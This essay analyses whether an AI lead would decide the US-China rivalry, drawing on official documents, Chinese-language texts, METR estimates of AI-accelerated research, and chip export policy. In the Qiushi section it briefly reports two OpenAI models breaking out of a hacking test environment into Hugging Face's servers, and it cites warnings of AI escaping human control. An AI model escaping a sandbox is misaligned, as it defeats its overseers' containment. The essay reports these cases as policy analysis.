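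Ding tested the idea on past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributed this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, helped by many practically trained mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding argued that Japan never did because computers spread more widely through the American economy.

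His argument does not necessarily favour China. In earlier work he found that China ranked much higher on measures of innovation than of diffusion, and warned that looking only at innovation led people to overestimate China's power. "AI Plus" can be seen as an attempt to correct that weakness. Some Americans want a similar correction at home. SCSP, Eric Schmidt's think tank, argued that the United States had to scale up AI and other new technologies faster to stay ahead.

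The most serious objection to Ding is that AI may not spread as electricity did. Factory owners needed decades to exploit electric motors because people had to redesign the buildings and learn new trades. An AI system that writes software and reorganises a company's procedures could do much of the comparable work itself, which would reduce the need for the broad supply of engineers that Ding's theory depends on. The country with the best systems might then also spread them fastest. If a lead at the frontier compounds, that country might even win before diffusion mattered. Ding's three historical cases predate such systems, so they cannot rule this out.

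The current figures give the objection limited support. People have taken up chatbots far faster than households took up electricity, but typing questions into a chatbot requires no reorganisation, and the Census figure of 18 per cent suggests that many firms had not begun to reorganise. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that the United States was first in AI innovation but 21st in adoption, so a lead in invention has not yet brought a lead in use. However, those figures date from early 2026, and AI agents that can take over whole projects have had little time to affect them.

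## AGI and superintelligence in official documents

A lead of a few months in frontier AI could settle the US-China rivalry only if the leader's next systems were extraordinarily powerful. People who expect such systems usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or superintelligence. Either could take over AI research and so widen its owner's lead. An official text that assumes a short lead could be decisive would normally use one of these terms or describe such a system.

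### The four core documents

The 2017 Plan lists general AI (通用人工智能, *tongyong rengong zhineng*) among its topics in basic theory. Under the heading of big-data intelligence, the State Council called for research on data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI. It set no date or target for this research and did not mention superintelligence. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* examines some 30 organisations in three fields that the Plan names (conventional AI research, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces) and concludes that China views this work as moving toward general AI. The paper may be right about the scientists' hopes, but the Plan doesn't connect general AI with outdoing any other country.

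The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also treated more general AI as a research topic that deserved public funding. Its argument for winning the AI competition relies on AI speeding up science, industry and warfare, and would be equally strong if no machine ever matched a person at every kind of task.

Biden's 2024 memorandum uses neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". It refers to "frontier" models and increasingly general-purpose systems, which already existed. Its closest reference to self-improving AI is in a passage on safety testing. Government testers were to check whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models with the same abilities. The memorandum therefore treats AI that builds AI as a hazard and does not present it as a way to beat China.

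Both terms are also missing from the Action Plan. Its introduction predicts "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" all at once, but it attributes these benefits to AI in general.

Officials may have had views on AGI that these four texts leave out. In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein that he expected something like AGI within about four years. Sullivan had told the government to prepare for both exponential growth in AI and a plateau. Officials who believed that AGI was near could still have left it out of a presidential memorandum, because the term has no agreed definition and an agency cannot easily carry out an order about a system that does not exist yet. But because the four texts omit AGI, nobody can cite them as official statements that the goal of the race is AGI.

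### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked for items in the AI ecosystem to receive a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

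The two parts of the commissioners' definition of AGI don't fit together well, because a country could meet the first without meeting the second. They first described systems as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains, which is roughly the usual meaning of AGI. They then added that such systems would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence.

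This recommendation comes closer than any other official American text on AI to naming an end point, because a country either has acquired AGI or has not. It doesn't say what the United States would do with AGI, or why China could not build its own a year later. The commissioners described the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership", which a rival could take away. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, went a little further when he told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

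The recommendation had no legal force because the commission, like NSCAI, can only advise. Congress created it in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, and party leaders in both houses choose its twelve members. Its members speak for themselves, although Trump later made one supporter of the idea, Helberg, an under secretary of state.

A year later Congress took a much smaller step. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the defence secretary to set up a steering committee on future AI and named AGI among the subjects to study. This put the term into a statute, but as a possibility the Pentagon should plan for.

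Trump's Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, is meant to speed up science. The White House fact sheet of November 2025 describes a closed-loop platform in which AI proposes experiments and learns from the results. The programme might help somebody reach AGI, but the executive order does not make AGI the goal.

### How AI became "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the US government began using the technical term "superintelligence" with a new meaning. Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake and proposed the name "super intelligence" instead. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media site, to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. Stanciuc reported that 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The order that followed cites no other consultation.

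Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September. The order requires agencies to refer to AI as "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law permits. Heads of several leading AI companies were at the White House that day and signed a separate accord, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

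The order renames AI as Super Intelligence (SI) but keeps the existing definition. The law firm Wiley explained that SI covers everything that the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act already defines as AI. *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". In federal usage, a bank's fraud detector and film recommendation software are therefore now forms of Super Intelligence.

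Bostrom and most researchers since have used the word "superintelligence" very differently. Jason Blazakis's opinion article *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes superintelligence as machines that "outthink the best human minds in nearly every field". A week before the order, Croxton pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026), published by the defence news site Defense One, that Trump was reusing an existing technical term.

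Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to draft a federal definition of SI for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. The press does not seem to have reported a draft by early December, though Kratsios could have delivered one without publishing it.

Wiley's lawyers expected whatever he wrote to build on his 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. He also described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and promoting the country's technology abroad. These policies concern existing AI, so a definition based on them would probably stay broad. If he instead limited SI to systems that outperform people, the new name would no longer apply to most of the software the government uses.

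Agencies began by changing labels. NASA has had an explainer on AI on its website since May 2024. The page is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) and has a note saying that NASA is updating its communications to follow the order.

### The race on si.gov

The White House's website for its AI programmes, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* (si.gov), opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Compared with the administration's earlier wording, most of the rest of the site suggests that "Super Intelligence" is a new label for AI. But a reader who knows the technical term could easily take the opening as announcing a race for superintelligence, which the four core documents never announced.

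| Subject | Earlier official wording | Wording on si.gov |
|---|---|---|
| The contest | A race to achieve dominance in AI | "a race for Super Intelligence" |
| Why it matters | The "largest AI ecosystem" brings standards and other benefits | The "largest SI ecosystem" does |
| Genesis Mission (2025) | AI for scientific discovery | "SI-for-Science initiative" |
| Export programme (2025) | American AI technology stack | "The American SI Stack" |
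| Competition for schools | Presidential AI Challenge | "Presidential SI Challenge" |

The clearest case is the school competition, in which pupils and teachers are asked to become "SI ready" and to build with "powerful tools available today". The site also counts executive orders on Super Intelligence across both of Trump's terms. He signed the first in 2019, when nobody called the existing image classifiers and translation programs superintelligent. The site quotes him as saying, in the present tense, that the United States "is the Leader in SI".

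The argument for winning still rests on having the largest ecosystem. That emphasis on size would be odd in a race to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because one laboratory with one sufficiently powerful system might matter more than any number of customers.

That evidence makes it very unlikely that the White House used si.gov to announce a race to machines beyond human ability, but it does not rule out that someone in the administration wants one. An official who did could now write "we must win the race for SI" in a policy paper, and readers could not tell which meaning he intended. Trump himself may still understand "superintelligence" in its older sense. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), takes its title from his remark on the subject, "It may be too super".

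The new name was introduced while Americans were arguing about the original concept. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on 23 September that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to prohibit superintelligence, while people in industry and government were calling for a pause on the most advanced AI. Six days later, the executive branch adopted "super intelligence" as a term so broad that a ban on it would also cover fraud detectors. Blazakis argued that the renaming mattered because Trump had entered a dispute about whether such machines would bring abundance or disaster. He is probably right about the effect on public debate, but the order takes no position on when superintelligence in the technical sense will arrive or who would benefit.

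American strategies that use "superintelligence" in the technical sense come from outside the government. RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for federal agencies but whose advice they don't have to follow, published a paper on how the United States could secure "geopolitical advantage on an uncertain path to superintelligence". *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarised it eight days before Trump signed the order. RAND proposed a strategy of "Freedom of Action", which means spending money now to keep options open because nobody knows how the next phase will go. The strategy aims for both American advantage and human survival. It calls on the government to watch the frontier at home and abroad, develop ways of verifying possible international agreements and modernise its security institutions. Even though RAND was planning for superintelligence, it did not assume that racing was the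 best policy.

### 通用人工智能 in Chinese texts since 2023

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, became politically important on 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. At a meeting on the economy, the Politburo called on officials to attach importance to developing AGI, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. This was one sentence in a long readout that also covered topics such as property and local debt, but officials could not ignore it because it came from the Party's top leaders.

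What Chinese officials mean by 通用人工智能 is uncertain. 通用 means "in general use" or "general-purpose", and Chinese engineers also use it for standard parts that fit many machines. The full term can mean a machine with human-level ability in all areas, or just a model that handles many tasks, such as ChatGPT. Translating it as "AGI" implies the first meaning.

Officials in Beijing seem to have treated 通用人工智能 as meaning general-purpose AI rather than human-level AI. In May 2023 the city government published measures to promote it that covered computing power, training data, large language models and trial uses in fields such as medicine and finance, none of which requires expecting human-level machines. The readout of Xi's speech to the April 2025 study session on AI, the most authoritative later text on the subject, does not use the term.

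Researchers disagree about how much the goal of human-level AI matters in China. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that the country's top state-funded institutes were exploring routes to AGI other than large language models, including approaches that embody AI algorithms. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng writes that the United States is gambling on reaching AGI first, while China favours specialised systems with practical returns over speculative breakthroughs. The two accounts are compatible if the state funds some institutes to pursue AGI while it asks ministries and provinces for applications. Di's account fits the "AI Plus" targets better, but *Wuhan's AI Development* shows that China has not given up on AGI.

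Chinese writers have a separate term for superintelligence, 超级人工智能 (*chaoji rengong zhineng*), literally "super AI". In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators, Peng Fei, and Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Peng distinguished it from 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence), which he said people discussed with enthusiasm. The Party press therefore retains a distinction that the White House removed from federal usage eight months after the conversation ran.

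Some Chinese companies are bolder than the official texts. jacquesthibs noted that the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps designing better AI, "a very plain idea". It seemed to him that Chinese AI companies had begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

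On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Party journal *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay by Qing Yuan (青原), apparently a pen name. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发, *zhineng baofa*) AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

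In English, "intelligence explosion" refers to I. J. Good's process of machines designing ever better machines. Qing Yuan's Chinese term is slightly ambiguous because it uses 爆发 (*baofa*), the word for a volcano erupting or a war breaking out. jacquesthibs found that some Chinese readers understood the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst", which might mean only that AI is advancing very fast. Others use 爆炸 (*baozha*), the word for a bomb going off. 余华莘 (2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, a column for the news site Sina, used 智能爆炸 for the stage at which automated researchers make ten years of progress in one year.

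The rest of the essay supports the stronger translation. Qing Yuan described AI as a technology that can improve itself through repeated cycles, and wrote that advanced agents were already showing features of "continuous self-evolution" (持续自我进化). Qing Yuan would have had little reason to mention these points if the claim were only that AI was progressing rapidly.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. According to jacquesthibs, other readers might see it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. These views can both be right, because Sheehan was judging the outlet, and an essay under a pen name ranks far below a speech by Xi. The editors evidently stood by the essay, since *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage about human survival word for word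 in an article of its own on 27 November.

Qing Yuan treated Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai as the guide for everything in the essay after the diagnosis. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* translates Xi as telling the international audience that "we must" build safeguards and "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control". The essay repeats that last phrase almost exactly. Its sentences about an intelligence explosion and human survival do not quote or cite Xi, so officials can treat human control as settled policy but have no such instruction about extinction.

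The warning was also less sudden than it looked from abroad. On 24 July a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website described how two OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking skills, had broken out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The commentary retold Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips, and called loss of control a real risk. But it mentioned the threat to human survival only as Elon Musk's opinion, alongside the contrary view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It used the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) only in that passage. In November Qing Yuan stated the danger in the printed journal without attributing it to any foreigner.

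Chinese officials had sounded more dismissive in between. After a week of American warnings about human extinction, China rejected the "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke. She thought Beijing was more immediately afraid that people would use AI to tear society apart. The paper's news report from a day earlier, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), described policymakers who had been preparing for some of the risks the Americans were warning about. The Party may have objected to the American tone, or to Americans setting the agenda, more than to the idea of these risks.

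Qing Yuan presented an intelligence explosion as a danger to human beings in general, not as something a country could win. The essay names neither AGI nor superintelligence, and it never uses 优势, the ordinary word for "advantage". On military AI, Qing Yuan worried that faster decisions and mistaken algorithms would make conflicts escalate, not that one side would become unbeatable. Qing Yuan also complained that "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, were dividing the AI supply chain, widening the gap between rich and poor countries and destroying trust between great powers by imposing round after round of export controls.

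Qing Yuan did, however, open by writing that AI was profoundly reshaping the international balance of power, much as Trump had written in the Action Plan, and closed by urging readers to stand at the crest of the wave, a common Chinese image for being in front. A separate passage discusses the intelligence explosion and leads to the conclusion that no single country could control the risks alone. By that reasoning, the first country to reach that point would be in as much danger as the rest. But Qing Yuan did not ask anyone to slow down, and proposed that governments begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

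## The argument that an AI lead would be decisive

Neither government has published a complete argument that a lead in AI would settle the US-China rivalry. Writers outside government, such as Bostrom and Aschenbrenner, supplied most of its parts. In its strongest form, it has four premises:

1. AI progress will reach a threshold that matters more than all the progress before it. The usual candidate is the point at which AI systems can do AI research as well as the best people.
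2. The first country to cross the threshold will pull further ahead, because its AI will speed up its AI research.
3. The lead will convert into military and economic power.
4. Rivals will be unable to catch up, copy the technology, steal it or block it in time.

If all four premises are true, and the new power is large enough to outweigh a rival's other strengths, a lead of a few months at the right moment could decide the contest. The argument needs all four. Without a threshold, there is no particular moment when being ahead matters most. If the lead does not widen, the rival soon reaches the same point. If the lead brings no power, it wins only prestige, and a rival that could catch up in time would restore the balance.

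### The core documents and the four premises

The table shows how far each core document accepts each premise. "Asserted" means that the document states the premise, "implied" that its wording suggests it, and "denied" that it states or plainly assumes the opposite. Where a document is silent, the table quotes the nearest passage. The standard for conversion is deliberately low. A document counts as asserting it if it predicts both economic benefits and military or security benefits from AI, of any size. The Commission's quotations are from NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, except the one on catching up, which is from Chapter 9.

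| Document | 1. Threshold | 2. Widening lead | 3. Conversion into power | 4. No timely catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Plan | Silent: "The development of AI has entered a new stage" | Silent: "to build China's first-mover advantage" | Asserted: "a new engine of economic development"; "elevate national defense strength" | Denied: "capability for leapfrog development" |
| Commission's report (2021) | Denied: "AI is not a single technology breakthrough" | Asserted: "advances in AI build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages" | Asserted: "a source of enormous power for the companies and countries that harness them" | Denied: "the gap is closing quickly" |
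| 2024 memorandum | Silent: "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" | Silent: "compounding algorithmic improvements" | Asserted: "enabling applications directly relevant to the national security mission, unlocking economic growth" | Denied: stolen know-how "would substantially lower the costs of recreating" powerful AI |
| Action Plan (2025) | Implied: "An industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once" | Silent: "promise to accelerate scientific advancement" | Asserted: "reap broad economic and military benefits" | Denied: "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future" |

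None of the four documents contains the whole argument or supports more than two of its premises. All the drafters expected AI to bring power, but they assumed that a country that is behind can catch up. Only the Commission asserted that a lead in AI grows by itself, and only the White House, in the Action Plan, hinted at a threshold. Under a stricter standard for conversion, which required enough power to outweigh a rival's other strengths, no document would be marked "asserted" in that column.

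Some of the marks are debatable. The commissioners denied that AI is a single breakthrough, but they could still have expected one future breakthrough to matter more than the rest, so "silent" would also be defensible. The 2024 memorandum's mark for catching up depends on a passage about espionage, in which the Biden administration warned that American companies' intellectual property often includes technical material that would make powerful AI much cheaper to recreate. Guarding that material makes sense only if a rival could use it.

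Someone who believes in a decisive lead could reply that most of the denials concern AI as it was when officials wrote them, and that China might be able to catch up now but not after the threshold. Officials who want more money also have a reason to say that the rival is close behind. The Action Plan is harder to explain this way, because it predicts that adversaries will soon have AI with the same dangerous abilities as the most powerful American models, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This forecast covers future frontier models as well as existing ones, and it implies that any lead would be short.

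### A threshold unlike earlier progress

The best reason to expect a threshold is still I. J. Good's idea that machines could design better machines. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from the independent evaluation group METR, notes that in under a decade, if recent trends hold, AI agents may match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects. It cites economic models in which automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months.

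AI companies already watch for automated research, and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has set an early warning threshold for it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators who had seen private company data judged it plausible that the models of mid-July 2026 had already crossed that threshold. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

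More than three months after mid-July, specialists with unusual access could say only that the models had plausibly crossed the line, which weakens the premise. If the crossing is that hard to identify, progress may be gradual, and a country slightly behind would be only slightly worse off. But the line was meant as an early warning of a more important change, so a sharper threshold could still lie ahead.

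People also disagree about what the threshold is. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

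The Action Plan's discussion of breakthroughs is less dramatic than its introduction. The plan calls large language models a paradigm shift and predicts that future breakthroughs "may similarly transform what is possible with AI". American companies led the shift to language models, but Chinese developers were building competitive ones within a few years. A breakthrough can therefore transform the field without giving its inventors a permanent lead.

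### Whether the leader pulls further ahead

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

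Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

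The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgement. The finding also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

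AI progress can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend lines by how well each predicted results that were not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. People invented that technique, and it spread quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first.

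METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past. Even if it is exactly right, it doesn't show that the leader is faster than its rival, as the premise requires, because Chinese developers can use AI in their research too. To see how much this matters, suppose that one country starts 12 months ahead, and that one unit of progress is what either country could achieve in a month at its original speed.

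| Case | Gap at the start | After one year | After two years | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their original speed | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 months |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 12 | 24 | 36 | 36 months |
| Both double their speed | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles its speed, but the follower can copy whatever is 12 months old | 12 | 24 | 24 | 12 months |

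When only the leader speeds up, it makes 24 units of progress a year and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows by 12 units every year. After two years, the follower would need three more years to reach the level the leader has already reached. When both speed up, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower can cover it in half the time, so the lead measured in months is shorter.

The result also changes if the follower can copy the leader's work after a fixed delay. The leader still gets further ahead during the first year, but after that the follower is reproducing work that the leader did at double speed, so the gap stops growing.

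These cases leave out the strongest version of the premise, in which the leader's speed keeps rising. If it doubled again in the second year while the follower's stayed the same, the gap would reach 60 units, or five years of the follower's work. METR's evidence is for roughly one doubling. Further doublings may follow, but they may be very expensive. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending was growing fourfold each year.

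### From better AI to power

The argument that an AI lead would be decisive is strongest for scientific research, which the Commission expected AI to speed up in every field, and for cyberattacks, which require no manufacturing. A government whose AI could find weaknesses in computer systems much faster than anyone else's might be able to exploit them before its rivals fixed them.

Other kinds of power take longer to build, and the Action Plan contains three reasons why. It says that slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, is holding AI back more than any shortage of models or tools, which is close to Ding's argument about diffusion. It warns that scientists will get little from AI's predictions unless they can also run many more experiments. It also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI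 hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. Better AI might eventually remove all three obstacles, but a leader would have to overcome them before losing its lead.

Nuclear weapons are an even harder problem for the argument that an AI lead would be decisive, because a rival that can retaliate can deter the leader without matching it in anything else. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities into more hands. In the second case, the leading country could become less secure as its technology spread. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had a similar fear about cheap commercial AI in 2021. It expected "rogue states, terrorists, and criminals" to obtain tools ranging from faked videos to lethal drones.

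### Catching up, copying, stealing and blocking

China's shortage of computing power is the best evidence that it might fail to catch up. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, Kyle Chan noted that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan wrote that the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if computing power and the race to AGI were all that mattered. This claim depends on assumptions much like those of the four-premise argument.

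The United States is also better placed to interrupt its rival's supplies. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

However, the cost of using any given level of AI is falling fast. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. This cost had fallen by about 47 per cent per quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold each year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost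 of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing.

The rate at which costs fall varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold on another. At Epoch's average rate, a country with a seventh of its rival's budget could afford the same performance about nine months later. China's share of new computing power since 2022 is roughly a seventh of the American share.

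That calculation understates the follower's disadvantage because it includes the cost of running a model but not the cost of training one. The omission matters less with open models, since someone else has already paid to train them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. China's largest open models need far more hardware, so their lag is probably shorter. A shorter lag would be consistent with the November 2026 estimate that the best American models were perhaps nine months ahead.

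The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) drew a different conclusion from the same prices. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, he argued that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This is a good reason to expect the leaders to keep their customers. It is weaker support for a decisive advantage, because a rival that gets a dangerous capability a year late still has it.

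Rivals can also obtain technology illegally. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is further evidence that know-how is worth taking. Such secrecy may delay copying, but a company would not need it if its lead were impossible to copy.

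A country that cannot catch up in AI might still be able to stop the leader. In 2021 Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant, 110 miles from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could therefore slow American AI, though Epoch's estimate suggests that a break in chip supplies would hurt China more. The Biden administration ordered intelligence officials to list the most plausible ways foreigners could disrupt the AI supply chain.

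Much of the dispute is about how long the lead would last. If followers need nine to twelve months to catch up, the leader has to turn its advantage into overwhelming power within that time. It might manage this in cyberspace, but it is much less likely to re-equip its armed forces, rebuild its industries and find a defence against nuclear retaliation so quickly. Believers in a decisive lead can answer that the leader would achieve far more in each month after the threshold. At double speed, nine months would bring 18 months of progress, which is still too little for most of those tasks. The models that predict many years of progress within months require a speed-up closer to tenfold, and METR did not find anything near that at Anthropic.

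## Whether governments act as if an AI lead were decisive

Officials may hold stronger views than they publish. If a government thought that an AI lead would settle its rivalry, that belief should affect what it sells, funds, keeps secret and agrees to.

### What a believer would do

Computing power is the AI input China lacks most, so an American government that expected an AI lead to be decisive would deny it to China and accept almost any consequence, including lost sales, angry companies and Chinese retaliation. None of these would matter much once the contest was over.

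A government that believed an AI lead were decisive would fund a crash programme, as the US did for the atomic bomb. The army ran the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.4 per cent of US national income in its peak year. The government would also guard a leading model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, much as it guards weapon designs, because a thief who copied them would get the lead at almost no expense. And it would refuse to accept joint limits on AI unless it could verify the rival's compliance, since a rival that cheated could gain the decisive lead.

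A government that was behind and believed an AI lead would be decisive would gather computing power from every source, legal or not. It would also welcome limits that slowed the leader, so calls for restraint are weaker evidence that a government doubts a lead would be decisive when they come from China than when they come from the United States.

| Conduct to expect from a believer | United States | China |
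|---|---|---|
| Deny the rival key inputs, or gather them, at almost any cost | Licenses some strong chips for sale and withholds better ones | Discourages some purchases of American chips but obtains others through smugglers and foreign data centres |
| Fund a crash programme | Relies mainly on private companies | Has large state funds for chips but has announced no crash programme for AGI |
| Guard model secrets | Dropped its export control on model weights | Lets companies publish the weights of leading models |
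| Refuse limits it cannot verify | Agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, without announcing any means of verification | Made the same agreement, by the American account |

A government that wanted to stay ahead but did not believe an AI lead would be decisive would do some of these things too. For example, it might withhold its best chips and sell older ones. The most informative decisions are therefore those on which the two beliefs would lead to opposite choices.

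### Selling the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China after the Commerce Department tightened its export rules in October 2023. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

Trump went further in December 2025 and let approved Chinese buyers order the H200, a much more powerful chip, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. Until then, officials had refused licences for such chips by default. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the trade site ChinaTechNews, reports that the Commerce Department then began judging each application separately. The department approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba, Tencent,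 Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on a Pentagon list of companies with ties to the Chinese military.

The number of approved chips is large compared with what China already has. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents according to the same commentary, is about a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. If most of the approved chips were H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, delivering them all would have increased that total by almost half.

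Most of the licensed chips may never arrive. Stan (2026) reported in September 2026, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, that they were still not being delivered. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. But the approvals are better evidence of American beliefs than the deliveries, because the approvals show what the administration was willing to sell.

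US officials argued that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to it. The reasoning is that programmers who work with Nvidia's chips also learn its software, which makes switching to Huawei's chips slow and expensive. Each sale also gives Nvidia money for research and denies Huawei a customer.

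Critics reply that the Chinese government has already decided to end this dependence. Chinese companies can train models on American chips now and change suppliers once domestic chips are good enough. Bessent's explanation for the missing orders, that the Chinese were trying to "build out their own chip stack", supports the critics. But he added that China was probably many years behind, so Lutnick could still be partly right.

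The critics also doubt that officials can control who gets the chips. The ChinaTechNews commentary cites a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department had cleared H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese firm whose registered address was empty and which had ties to a sanctioned investment fund.

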